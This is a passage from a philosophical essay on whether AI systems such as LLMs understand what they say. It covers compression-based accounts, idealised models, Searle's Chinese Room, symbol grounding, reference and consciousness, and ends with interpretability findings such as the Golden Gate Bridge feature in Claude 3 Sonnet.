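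Passing isn't enough for understanding, either. Suppose the experimenter made her drops in order from shortest to longest. The number of the drop would then predict the distance as well as the time does, so a rule that used only the number would save just as many bits. But it would fail if someone made the drops in a different order. Image classifiers can rely on the background of a picture in a similar way. If most of the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, "grass means cow" compresses the labels well, but it fails for a cow on a beach. Freeborn says that a system like this has compressed noise. That doesn't seem quite right, because cows really do tend to stand on grass. The rule fails because grass has nothing to do with what makes an animal a cow.

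Freeborn therefore adds a test of stability, which changes features that should make no difference to p and checks that the system's predictions stay about the same. Shuffling the drops would expose the shortcut with the falling balls, and moving the cow to a beach would expose the shortcut in that example. The wider the range of changes over which its predictions stay stable, the more the system understands. But whoever runs the test has to decide which features shouldn't matter, and Freeborn accepts that this depends partly on their interests. The decision is easy for falling balls because physicists already know which features matter. If a system predicts which patients will recover, and the doctors don't know what recovery depends on, they may be unable to tell whether the system is using a shortcut or has found something they didn't know.

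### Whether understanding is compression

Some computer scientists think that understanding is compression or, as the mathematician Gregory Chaitin put it, "comprehension is compression". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that a network can't become very good at predicting text without learning the rules of the world that the text describes. To predict the murderer's name in a detective story, for example, it has to use the clues. In information theory, better prediction allows better compression, because recording an outcome takes about −log₂ P bits, where P is the probability that the model gave it. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 8,192 takes 13 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in 32 takes five. The formula for falling bodies saves space because it gives the observed positions higher probabilities.

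Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, defends a version of this view for people. One person understands something better than another, in a given context, to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate description. When Wilkenfeld was a graduate student, another student memorised an entire proof that a system of logic is sound, so that he could write it out quickly in an exam. If that student had forgotten even one trivial step, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers the outline of the proof and the rules of the system, and can reconstruct the rest.

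A computer could also store the proof compactly by exploiting repeated strings of symbols. Wilkenfeld doesn't count this as understanding, because people could hardly ever use such a method, and he thinks of understanding as something that persons have. He is right about this case, but his reason would also exclude any good model too large or strange for a person to use. A better reason seems to be that the repeated strings are facts about the notation and have little to do with why the proof works.

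Queloz and Beckmann (2026) hold this view in *Why We Care About Understanding*. Their example is the catalogue of planetary positions that the astronomer Tycho Brahe compiled over two decades. A stenographer could make it much shorter by rewriting it in shorthand, whereas Johannes Kepler made it shorter by working out how the planets move. The stenographer's method would work on other texts in the same notation, but it wouldn't help anyone predict where Venus will be next month. Like the stenographer, a program that makes .zip files finds some structure in the text, such as which strings recur, but not in whatever the text is about.

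They call their own account "competence through predictive compression". A system understands a domain if and only if it has a mental model that is sensitive to the domain's structure and helps to predict and compress data about it. They use "mental model" broadly enough to include a chess grandmaster's feel for a position, which he may be unable to put into words. On this account, compression is a consequence of understanding. The ideal model M is the one that minimises

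L(future data | M) + λ L(M),

where λ is the weight given to simplicity. A physicist looking for a unifying law might set λ high, and an ethnographer studying one particular culture might set it low.

The reference to future data helps with a problem Wilkenfeld admits. He considers 22 data points that follow a quadratic curve with random error. A polynomial of degree ten can fit them more closely, and it may be shorter than the quadratic plus a list of 22 exact corrections. He accepts that the polynomial gives more understanding to someone who cares only about those 22 points, though the quadratic is better for understanding their place in the wider world. Queloz and Beckmann judge a model by how well it predicts points nobody has collected yet, and the polynomial will probably predict them badly because it has fitted the errors.

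A shorter set of principles is not always better. Logicians can define "and", "or", "not" and the other connectives from a single one, "not both". But "A or B" then becomes "not both (not both A and A) and (not both B and B)". Having fewer basic terms makes statements longer, which is a poor trade-off for everyday reasoning, although Queloz and Beckmann point out that finding the definition took real insight into logic.

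They also separate what understanding is from the signs people use to recognise it, such as explaining a principle concisely, predicting new cases, solving hard problems and answering questions about what would happen if things were different. Even mistakes can be a sign if they follow a pattern. A pupil who says that 27 + 15 = 32 has probably forgotten to carry, and her teacher can tell which parts of the method she knows. We look for such signs because we need to know whom to trust and learn from, and we can't watch a pilot handle every possible emergency before boarding the plane.

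If Queloz and Beckmann are right, human understanding often takes the form of a few clear principles partly because a person has to fit her model into a limited memory, show other people that she has it, and teach it to some of them. A machine trained only to predict accurately has none of these needs, so they expect it to develop "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated for anyone to state. In that case, the absence of neat principles would be poor evidence that a machine doesn't understand. A neat explanation would also be weaker evidence of understanding in a machine than in a person. Such signs are evidence of understanding because they are hard to produce consistently without a model, and Queloz and Beckmann claim this only about human beings.

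### Brahe, Kepler and Newton

Models can also be better or worse, as astronomers' understanding of the planets shows. Freeborn credits Brahe with a little understanding, because he could predict a planet's position a short time ahead by interpolating from his observations. Queloz and Beckmann say that Brahe couldn't predict the planets' movements, since he hadn't found the patterns behind them. Freeborn's description seems fairer, because even the assumption that a planet moves smoothly is enough for a rough short-term forecast, though not for much else.

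Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, that a line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and that planets farther from the Sun take longer to orbit it. A few numbers for each planet, such as the size of its orbit and how much it departs from a circle, could replace pages of positions. But Kepler couldn't say why the orbits were ellipses. Newton showed that they follow from a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Freeborn then discusses Carl Friedrich Gauss, whose work helps explain why the force weakens at that rate. If a field spreads out evenly from a point, then at twice the distance it covers a sphere with four times the area, so it is a quarter as strong.

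Newton's laws don't obviously give a shorter description of the planets alone than Kepler's do. Their advantage is clearer when the data also include moons, comets, tides and cannonballs, where Kepler's laws are little or no help. So on this measure, a model's depth depends partly on how much of the world it has to cover.

### A model that does no work

Suppose an engineer builds a box that contains both EQUATION and LOOK-UP but connects only LOOK-UP to the output. The box would contain a good model of falling bodies, but its answers would be the same without it. If having a model were enough for understanding, we would have to say the box understands falling bodies. Chen and colleagues cite this worry as one motivation for ability-based accounts.

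Freeborn's requirement that the system can use M to derive p is meant for such cases. One can test this by changing the model and checking whether the answers change. If the engineer changes g in the formula from 9.8 to 1.6 and the box still returns 19.6 metres for two seconds, its answers don't come from the formula.

But this brings the view closer to the ability view. Chen and colleagues quote a definition that requires a world model to be "behaviorally efficacious", and they ask whether this tacitly commits the view to abilities. It probably does. The model view needs a condition on performance to exclude the idle model, just as the ability view needs a condition on what happens inside the system. The two views still differ on why performance matters. For Dr Decode, good answers matter because they come from the model, and the same answers from a lookup table would not count.

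A harder case is a system that uses its model only some of the time. A student may apply Newton's laws correctly in an exam and still expect a ball dropped by a runner to fall straight down, though it actually keeps moving forward as it falls. Freeborn allows for degrees of understanding, so he can say that she understands the laws to some extent, which is more plausible than saying she understands them fully or not at all. He suspects that AI systems, too, often have "fractured" understanding that holds in some cases and not in others.

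### Models that are partly false

EQUATION's model is strictly false, since it leaves out the air, but Elgin thinks a model need only be "true enough" for its purpose. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, she argues that the regularities a model reveals are real, but that many of them show up only under idealising assumptions. Someone who tried to include every draught and every dent in the ball might never notice that the distance grows with the square of the time. If she is right, leaving out the air helps understanding in a way that a complete description couldn't.

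Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, holds that understanding requires a correct explanation, but that idealisations do not make an explanation incorrect. Physicists who explain why a gas's pressure rises when its volume shrinks often assume that the molecules exert no long-range forces on one another. This assumption is literally false, but Strevens interprets it as the true claim that these forces make no difference to whether the law approximately holds. On his view, economists who assume that people are perfectly rational are likewise claiming that irrationality makes no difference to whatever they are explaining, though he thinks it is often far from obvious that they are right.

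Strevens's reading gives a sensible result for EQUATION. Air barely affects how far a steel ball falls in one second, but it greatly affects a feather, so the same formula can help to explain the ball's fall correctly but would explain the feather's incorrectly. Elgin could say something similar by asking what the model is for. They disagree about why the idealisation helps. Strevens would credit the true claim it conveys, whereas Elgin, as she and many of her readers understand her view, denies that understanding has to rest on truth. *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods* proposes a reading of Elgin that narrows this gap by treating the falsehoods as useful instruments that don't themselves provide scientific understanding.

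Both sides can agree that some false models give no understanding. Strevens's example is a young-earth creationist who believes that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year. Her story may be coherent, and she may follow every part of it, but she doesn't understand how the canyon formed. Strevens allows that she does understand in a narrower sense of the word, but he thinks people hardly ever use that sense. Wilkenfeld includes accuracy in his definition of understanding but is willing to drop that requirement if the arguments go against it.

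Freeborn's standard, that a model be good enough for its purpose, is less strict than Strevens's. Ptolemy's model put the Earth at the centre, and astronomers used it to predict the planets' positions for well over a thousand years. Someone who used it might have met Freeborn's conditions for understanding something about where the planets would appear in the sky, but she didn't meet Strevens's conditions for understanding why they appeared there.

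### Regularities, causes and explanations

Freeborn's four conditions don't require a model to represent causes. Suppose storms occur on 20% of all days, but on 80% of days when the barometer is low. A system that had learned this would predict storms fairly well. However, if someone pushed the needle down by hand, the chance of a storm would still be 20%. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(storm | low reading) is 0.8 but P(storm | do(low reading)) is 0.2, where "do" marks an intervention. A model that gave 0.8 in both cases would have learned a real regularity but would wrongly treat storms as depending on the barometer reading.

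Freeborn responds by distinguishing kinds of systematic understanding. Structural understanding requires relations in the model to match relations in the target. His example is a student who predicts the decay of radioactive barium with the equation dN/dt = −λN, where N is the number of nuclei left and λ is a constant, unrelated to the weight on simplicity, that fixes how fast they decay. The student understands that the rate of decay is proportional to the number of nuclei remaining. She would have reductive understanding if she could derive this proportionality from a more fundamental theory, such as a theory of the nucleus. For causal understanding, her model would also have to correctly predict the effects of interventions. Freeborn develops only the structural kind in detail, and he says that meeting his conditions may not be enough for the strongest kinds of scientific understanding.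 So a machine that meets them has more than a look-up table does, but it may still be unable to answer Woodward's what-if questions.

Strevens would not count that as scientific understanding. He holds that someone understands why a phenomenon occurs if and only if she grasps a correct explanation of it, and that knowing the explanation may not be enough. He imagines a person who knows Newton's laws and has learned from a reliable source that Kepler's laws follow from them. If she can't see how they follow, she doesn't understand why Kepler's laws hold. But a person can understand something without being able to put it into words. Someone who has played with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, may grasp why the planets sometimes seem to move backwards in the sky but be unable to explain it without the orrery.

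A computer program can derive Kepler's laws from Newton's line by line, which the person in Strevens's example can't do. Whether the program grasps the derivation depends on what grasping is. In 2013 Strevens described grasping as direct mental apprehension, a basic relation between mind and world that he didn't try to analyse. If understanding requires grasping of this kind, finding the right model inside a machine can't show that the machine understands.

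Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, has since proposed a more definite account, in which to grasp a property is, roughly, to be able to recognise instances of it. One could test a machine for this ability. The program that derives Kepler's laws might well fail, because it has only handled the symbols for mass and force and may be unable to recognise either in the world.

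## The view that understanding requires contact with the world or consciousness

Suppose a system passes all three functional tests for car engines. It derives its answers from a model of how the parts depend on one another, its explanations correctly predict what a repair would change, and it can tell when its model doesn't cover a kind of engine. Most defenders of the ability-based and model-based accounts would say that it understands engines. Some philosophers think it might still understand nothing about them. Some hold that it would also need some contact with engines, or at least something that connects its words to them, while others hold that it would have to be conscious.

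### The Chinese Room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. People can infer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although that isn't stated in the story. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they had a "script", a store of information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the programs literally understood the stories.

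Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines following a computer program himself. He is locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, which he can't read. People outside pass in two more batches, with rules in English for matching characters by their shapes and passing others back. Unknown to him, the three batches are a script, a story and some questions, and the characters he passes out are answers. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native Chinese speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, and to the people outside both sets of answers look equally good, but he understands only the English stories.

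The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises the reasoning as two premises and a conclusion:

1. If "strong AI" is true, there is a program for conversing in Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Searle uses the term "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. He denies only that running a program is enough by itself for understanding. He thinks that brains are machines that think, and he allows that Martians with brains made of different stuff might think too. In his view, a brain produces understanding through its physical and chemical powers. Just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, a program that copies the pattern of a brain's activity need not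 have those powers.

This argument goes further than Block's objection to the look-up table, which applies only to very simple processing. Searle could follow rules of any complexity by hand, including rules that contain an excellent model of restaurants or engines. He would say that the engine system understands nothing if it only runs a program. He says that the computer's understanding is zero, not partial like his own understanding of German.

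Searle accepts that people could not resist crediting a robot with a mind if it behaved just like a human being. But he thinks they should stop once they learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. If researchers opened up the engine system and found a working model of an engine, Dr Decode would be more confident that the system understood engines, while Searle would say that they had found the program and no longer had any reason to think the system understood anything.

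### Whether the room understands

The most common reply, known as the "systems reply", is that the second premise should be about the whole system, which includes the rules, the stored characters and the scratch paper as well as Searle. Its defenders agree that Searle doesn't understand Chinese, but they say that the system does.

Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and the characters, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. Everything in the system would then be in him, and he still wouldn't know which character meant "hamburger". Since the system would be just a part of him, he concludes that it couldn't understand Chinese if he didn't.

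That last step is doubtful. The philosopher Jack Copeland points out that parts of our brains solve equations that enable us to catch cricket balls, though most of us couldn't solve them ourselves. David Cole, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry, asks what would happen if the people outside asked in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers wouldn't describe Searle's height or breakfast. If anyone understands the questions, it is someone created by the running program, with a different history and different opinions from Searle's. Searle's ignorance of Chinese would then be no evidence about what that person understands, even if they share a head.

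Searle replies that the part of him that speaks English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only that one squiggle follows another. He adds that the only reason to suppose that something in him understands Chinese is that the answers are good, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. He is right that his critics haven't shown that the room contains a second mind. But his argument works only if there isn't one, and his support for that is mostly how absurd it seems that a man and some bits of paper could jointly understand Chinese.

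Paul and Patricia Churchland doubt that this reaction is reliable. They imagine someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. He is wrong because he moves the magnet far too slowly to produce visible light. Searle's room is also very slow. An LLM that uses a trillion adjustable values to produce a token needs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each value. A person doing one step per second by hand would take more than 60,000 years to produce one token and more than a million years to produce a short sentence. Few people can have a reliable intuition about whether a process like that involves any understanding.

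The rulebook image may also mislead. Kim, in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, argues that the Chinese Room is persuasive because it resembles the AI of 1980, when people wrote the rules by hand and the symbols for "mountain" and "river" had no connection unless a rule supplied one. Training gives an LLM internal representations in which related words are systematically connected, without anyone having written those connections down. Kim does not claim that this makes Searle's conclusion false, and it does not affect the second premise. Searle could spend his life working through an LLM's arithmetic without learning any Chinese. He had also considered a program that simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain, and imagined running it with water pipes and valves. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, he then relies on the intuition that waterworks don't understand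 anything, not just on his own failure to understand Chinese.

### Giving the room a body

Most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen or eaten one. The "robot reply" is that a computer could know too if it controlled a body with a camera, arms and legs. Searle says that the body wouldn't add any understanding. Some of the symbols that reach him in the room could come from a camera, and some that he sends out could move the robot's arms, but he would still just be matching shapes. He also thinks that anyone who makes this reply has conceded that understanding isn't only manipulating symbols.

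The philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed that running the brain's program is not enough for having beliefs, but he thought a computer could have them if it had the right causal connections to the world. He said that a man sitting in a robot's head and passing slips of paper is the wrong kind of connection, but that this doesn't rule out every other kind.

Searle and Fodor have different intuitions about where meaning comes from. Searle judges by what the man in the room can tell about his symbols, which is nothing. For Fodor, a symbol's meaning depends on what it is connected to, even if the man is unaware of the connection. Many philosophers had moved towards Fodor's position by the early 1980s, partly because of Hilary Putnam's work on reference, but Searle continued to tie meaning to the speaker's own point of view. On Fodor's view, the engine system could understand engines if it had the right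 links to them, though it is difficult to say which links are right.

### Learning from words alone

The equation for the decay of radioactive barium, dN/dt = −λN, has the same form as a common equation for the loss of a drug from the blood. Nothing in the equation makes it about barium rather than the drug. A student who uses it knows what N stands for, but if the equation is inside a machine, something else has to connect N to the barium. This is the symbol grounding problem, and it arises even for an explanation that names all the right causes.

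Stevan Harnad, who named the problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), compares the computer to someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each character she looks up is defined only by more characters, so she never learns what any of them mean. Scholars have deciphered dead languages in a similar way, but they started with a language they already spoke and a knowledge of what people tend to write about, which someone with no first language would lack.

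Harnad's solution is to connect some words directly to things. A child who can pick out horses and stripes by sight can attach words to both. She can then learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and recognise the first zebra she sees. So most words don't need their own contact with the world, as long as they can be explained using words that have it.

If the engine system learned only from text, then by Harnad's standard its answers have meaning only for its readers, even if it passes the test for causally grounded explanations. When the system predicts that the engine will stall, a mechanic has to read the sentence, look at the engine and decide whether the prediction came true. The prediction may be right every time, but the mechanic, not the system, connects the word "stall" to a stalled engine. A system that could recognise a stalled engine through its own camera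 would make at least part of that connection itself.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020; NLU is natural language understanding). Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk, and when A describes a catapult she has invented for throwing coconuts, it gets away with congratulating her because B has responded to other news that way. But when a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks, and she asks how to defend herself, the octopus can't help because it has no idea what bears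 or sticks are.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between the form of language, such as marks or sounds, and something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning. In their story, the octopus therefore couldn't recognise a coconut if one sank past it, or give useful advice about an unfamiliar emergency. The second claim has held up badly as a forecast about language models, since LLMs that learned mostly from text now give sensible answers to questions about bears and sticks. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the octopus heard only two people, while LLMs have processed many descriptions of bears. But Bender and Koller's argument doesn't depend on the amount of text. The success of LLMs doesn't settle whether they have learned what "bear" means, but it shows that people can't always tell from conversation that a system has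 had no contact with bears.

### Borrowing a connection

Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm", he still referred to elms, because other people in his community could tell the difference. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen use this idea to answer Bender and Koller in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). The text that an LLM learns from consists of words with a history of being used to talk about things like elms and bears, not just shapes. If a person can refer to elms by picking up the word from others, an LLM might be able to do the same without having seen a tree.

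In another of Putnam's examples, an ant crawling across sand happens to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill. Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, uses the ant to show how an observer can read meaning into marks that had none for whatever made them. But an LLM's use of "Churchill" isn't a coincidence like the ant's line. The model produces the name because people wrote about the man, and if they had called him something else, it would use that name instead. It is still unclear whether an LLM belongs to the community of speakers in the way a person does, because someone who borrows a word usually intends to use it as others do, and an LLM may have no intentions.

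Referring to something also requires much less than understanding it. Putnam could talk about elms while knowing very little about them, and Mandelkern and Linzen make a claim only about reference. Their argument matters more when combined with the functional tests. If the community connects the engine system's words to engines, and the system's model lets it grasp how an engine works, someone who denies that it understands engines can no longer object that its words aren't about anything.

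In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière look for an LLM's connection to the world in its internal states, using a theory of meaning based on biological functions. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping is why animals with hearts survived. An internal state can likewise have the function of representing something if it carries information about that thing and persisted because the information was useful to the system. Training can give an LLM's internal states this function, as natural selection gave the heart the function of pumping.

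The function of an LLM's internal states depends partly on what its training rewarded. When an LLM learns to predict text, its states may acquire only the function of tracking which words come next. In the second stage of training, people also rate its answers for accuracy. If training preserves a state because it helped the model correctly answer which engines would stall, that state could have the function of representing something about engines. This account is promising, but it depends on raters rewarding accuracy. If they reward answers that merely sound right to them, the state may instead have the function of tracking what they believe about engines.

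On this account, the three functional tests can't determine whether a system understands engines. A second system that was identical to the first by chance would pass the same tests, but its states would have no function, because nothing selected them. Its model of an engine would not be about engines, although it would be just as useful to a mechanic. People who find this hard to accept may say instead that a system's history is evidence of understanding but not part of it.

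A simpler reply to the objection that LLMs lack contact with the world is that they have it through us. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi point out in *Understanding without Consciousness* that people have no direct access to the world either, since everything they know about it comes through sense organs, nerves and other people. They describe the people who write the training text as something like an LLM's senses. But an eye responds to light regardless of anyone's opinions, whereas people who write about engines have already decided what is worth mentioning and what causes what, so their writing is closer to testimony. Testimony can still help someone understand. A historian learns about ancient Rome from testimony and surviving objects, and we don't deny that she understands it just because she has never been there. However, she has met people, eaten bread and seen buildings,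 so she knows from experience what much of the testimony is about.

### Images and tools

Many LLMs now take images as well as text, and can use tools to search the web, run programs or control other machines. Bender and Koller's argument no longer applies directly to such systems, because they can learn from more than the form of language. A system that learns to match the word "piston" with photographs of pistons also has some of what Harnad asked for. Searle would still object, because the image reaches the computer as numbers, which the man in the room could also process. Mollo and Millière argue that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for a system's states to be about the world. On their view, a camera affects what a state represents only if training has given the state a suitable function.

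Huh and colleagues found in 2024 that as image models and text models improve, they tend to arrange things in increasingly similar ways. If the text model places "cat" closer to "dog" than to "lorry", the image model is likely to do the same with pictures. Gröger and colleagues found in 2026 that much of the overall similarity disappears after correcting for the size of the models, but that the models still largely match in which things they place close together. Kim, who discusses Huh and colleagues' work, thinks the best explanation for the similarity is that the same world constrains both kinds of model. The similarity could also be partly due to the same people writing the captions, taking the photographs and choosing what to include. And an arrangement alone doesn't determine what it is an arrangement of, just as the form of the decay equation doesn't make it about barium.

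Tools add something different from images, because the result of an action doesn't depend on how anyone describes it. A program the system writes either runs or crashes. If the octopus could build the coconut catapult and watch where the coconuts landed, it would no longer be guessing from A's messages. But the kind of contact depends on the tool. A system that writes and runs code has about as much contact with programs as a human programmer does, but none with car engines. A defender of the contact requirement could therefore accept that the system understands programs and still doubt that it understands engines, even if it did equally well on the functional tests for both.

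### Grasping as experience

Searle's 1980 argument was about understanding, but by 2010 he was describing its conclusion in terms of consciousness as well. Harnad has argued that a robot with properly grounded symbols would still lack feeling, including the feeling of understanding. Neither explains in detail what experience contributes to understanding. Bourget tries to do so in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* (2015) by giving an account of grasping, which Strevens had left unanalysed two years earlier. On Bourget's account, to grasp a proposition at a given moment is to have a conscious experience with that proposition as its content.

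He begins with cases where someone comes to grasp something better without changing her relevant beliefs. Jane has smoked for over fifteen years and knows all about the risks. When a colleague who also smokes gets lung cancer, she learns nothing new about the dangers, but she finally grasps them and quits. In another case, a pupil knows that the Sun has about 1,300,000 times the volume of the Earth, but grasps this better when she pictures an apple seed beside a basketball. In a third, a person who has never experienced colour knows that ripe tomatoes are red but doesn't fully grasp it. Knut Nordby, a scientist with no colour vision, said that his thorough knowledge of the physics and physiology of colour couldn't help him understand what colours are really like.

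The main alternative is that someone grasps a proposition to the extent that she can draw the right conclusions from it and act on them. A machine could in principle do that without being conscious. Bourget objects that it's hard to say how many conclusions are enough. Every proposition has infinitely many consequences, and a person can draw only a finite number of them, so if we measured her grasp by the proportion, it would always be zero. He also thinks that the ability to draw conclusions isn't enough. He can draw conclusions from the Sun's volume, about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ cubic kilometres, such as that it is larger than his house, but he doesn't feel that he grasps how big it is.

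The objection about infinity seems weak. A teacher judges a pupil's grasp of fractions by asking about the consequences that matter for the subject, not by measuring it as a share of everything that follows from them. Woodward's what-if questions narrow these consequences down further. The example of the Sun is better, but what Bourget lacks seems to be a mental picture of its size. An astrophysicist lacks that picture too, yet she may understand very well why the Sun is the size it is. Bourget also says that grasping is independent of truth and justification, so he is describing at most one ingredient of what Strevens or Grimm means by understanding.

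Bourget's account also implies that humans have only a partial grasp of some things they reason about well. People see at once that 7 × 100 = 700, but few see that 111 × 1100100 = 1010111100, though this is the same fact in binary notation. Bourget infers that with large numbers we mostly grasp the symbols and the rules, and use them to imitate a thinker who grasps the numbers themselves. Searle does something similar in the room. If Bourget is right, an engine system without consciousness would grasp nothing about engines, however well it did on the three tests. But an accountant would also have only a weak grasp of the large sums she adds, and a mathematician would not fully grasp the four-dimensional shapes she proves theorems about. Most people would say that the mathematician understands these shapes better than almost anyone else.

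In *Why Mary Left Her Room*, McSweeney endorses Bourget's arguments against the inferential view and ties grasping to a match between what a person experiences and what they have been thinking about. On her account, too, a system with the right inferences and nothing more would lack the act of grasping.

### The feeling of understanding

Keil's work on everyday devices suggests that the experience of understanding is not a good guide to whether someone understands, although one might expect it to be if experience is what matters. In experiments that he and Leonid Rozenblit published in 2002, people rated their understanding of things such as zips and flush toilets lower after trying to write out how each one works.

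This evidence counts against anyone who treats the feeling of understanding as what a machine lacks. It doesn't refute Bourget, who distinguishes experiencing a proposition from feeling that one understands it. Someone could feel sure that she understood how a toilet works while having no experience with the right content. But this defence makes his view harder to apply, because he also holds that most of the experiences involved in thinking probably go unnoticed. A person therefore can't always tell by introspection whether she has had the right one. Other people would have to judge from what she says and does, as they would with a machine.

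The Sassoli de Bianchis separate meaning from conscious access to it. They hold that operating with meaning is being sensitive to how concepts relate in different contexts, and that conscious experience enriches understanding but does not constitute it. On their view, a person who sees red for the first time gains a new way of accessing something she already understood. They compare understanding to dancing, which people can do well while barely aware of their movements. They agree with Searle that his original room doesn't understand Chinese, but say this is because its simple rulebook contains no model of how meanings relate. They argue that an LLM that translates an unpublished poem must have such a model, so it understands, whether or not it is conscious.

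Their distinction is useful, but part of their argument is circular. They define meaning by its structure, then say that nobody can call an LLM's understanding a mere simulation because there is no further test that the LLM fails. Searle would reject the definition. They also rely on research that uses the mathematics of quantum theory to describe how people combine concepts, and they report that human language and LLM text share the same quantum-like patterns. This is weak evidence that an LLM understands what it writes, because anything that learned to imitate human writing closely enough would reproduce those patterns.

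Kim divides understanding into three parts and judges each separately. Structural understanding is having representations that capture how things in the world are related. Self-modelling is having access to one's own internal states, so that reports about them depend on the states themselves. The phenomenal part is subjective experience. The man in the Chinese Room has plenty of experience but, with respect to Chinese, almost no structural understanding or self-modelling. A present-day LLM has some structural understanding and a limited ability to report on its own states, but whether it has any experience is unknown. The engine system would do well on the structural part, and its ability to recognise its limits might reflect some self-modelling.

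Under this division, people who disagree about whether the engine system understands may agree about the first two parts and differ only on whether the third is required. Searle would reject the division, though, because he thinks that without a mind the structure has no meaning. None of the three parts is contact with the world, so a system could have all of them to a high degree and still not satisfy Harnad's original requirement.

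### Patterns and norms

Krzanowski argues that even a conscious LLM might understand nothing it writes. He imagines a person who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean. The copier is conscious and draws the signs on purpose, but only an Egyptologist finds meaning in them. Krzanowski thinks readers supply the meaning of an LLM's text in the same way. For the text to mean something to the model, the model would need commitments that could be correct or incorrect from its own point of view, and the ability to recognise its mistakes.

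The copier does show that consciousness isn't enough for understanding. But he would also fail every functional test, since he couldn't answer a single question about the inscription, so we can learn little from his case about a system that can. Krzanowski thinks LLMs are in the same position as the copier because training adjusts them to predict text without reference to what the text means. But natural selection also works without reference to meaning, and it produced people, who do understand. Krzanowski allows that commitments of the right kind could in principle emerge from a complex enough system, though he sees no mechanism for them in current LLMs.

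Sambrotta made a related claim in 2025, that LLMs follow statistical patterns and not norms of inference. The two differ when people commonly reason badly. For example, many people conclude from "if it rained, the street is wet" and "the street is wet" that it rained, though someone may have washed the street. A system that only followed the patterns in human writing would make this mistake as often as people do, while someone who follows the norm would see that the inference is invalid, however common it is.

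If Sambrotta's claim is about behaviour, further training can weaken it. When a program checks a model's proofs and rewards only the valid ones, the model can learn to avoid mistakes that are common in the text it first learned from. But the claim may be that avoiding mistakes is different from recognising them as mistakes. A child who learns arithmetic by correction eventually cares whether her answer is right, not just whether her teacher marks it wrong. The engine system does something similar when it withdraws a diagnosis because the car turns out to be electric, so its behaviour meets at least part of Krzanowski's demand. Whether it meets the rest depends on whether the system was trying to find the fault, as a mechanic would, or only producing the kind of answer that training had rewarded, and its behaviour might be identical in both cases.

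## What lies behind correct answers

An engineer who opened EQUATION and LOOK-UP would find a formula in one and a table in the other. Opening a neural network is less informative, because it contains only a very large number of adjusted values. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what these values compute. They look for parts of the network that respond to a particular thing, such as a bridge or a number, and change those parts to see what happens to the output.

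The philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025) draw on this research in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* to argue that LLMs do more than continue text from its surface statistics. They sort the findings into three tiers. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects the different ways one thing can appear, such as a bridge's name, a description of it and a photograph. It has state-of-the-world understanding if it also connects things as they are connected in the world and can keep track when the facts change. It has principled understanding if it replaces a collection of facts with a rule that generates them.

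### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Each layer of a network represents its input as a long list of numbers, or equivalently as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many researchers think that networks represent a concept as a direction in this space, called a feature. The further the point lies in the "bridge" direction, the more strongly the network represents a bridge. A single number rarely corresponds to a single concept, because layers seem to represent more features than they have numbers. To separate the features, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct the list by activating only a few of its very many units. Ideally, each unit then stands for one feature, though researchers disagree about how reliably the method works.

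In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used this method to find millions of features in the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. As Beckmann and Queloz recount, one feature responded strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether it was named, described indirectly, mentioned in another language or shown in a picture. The feature responded only weakly to similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks, so it wasn't just a feature for bridges or famous sights.

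To test whether the feature affected what the model wrote or was only a by-product, the researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, Claude normally answers that it is an AI and doesn't have one. With the feature turned up, it said it was the Golden Gate Bridge and described its orange colour and towers. This shows that the model's output depends on the feature.

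However, the feature never reaches ten times its maximum in ordinary use. So the experiment shows that the feature can make the model talk about the bridge, but it shows less about how much the model normally relies on the feature. Conceptual understanding is also a modest achievement, since someone might recognise the bridge in any photograph without knowing what holds it up.

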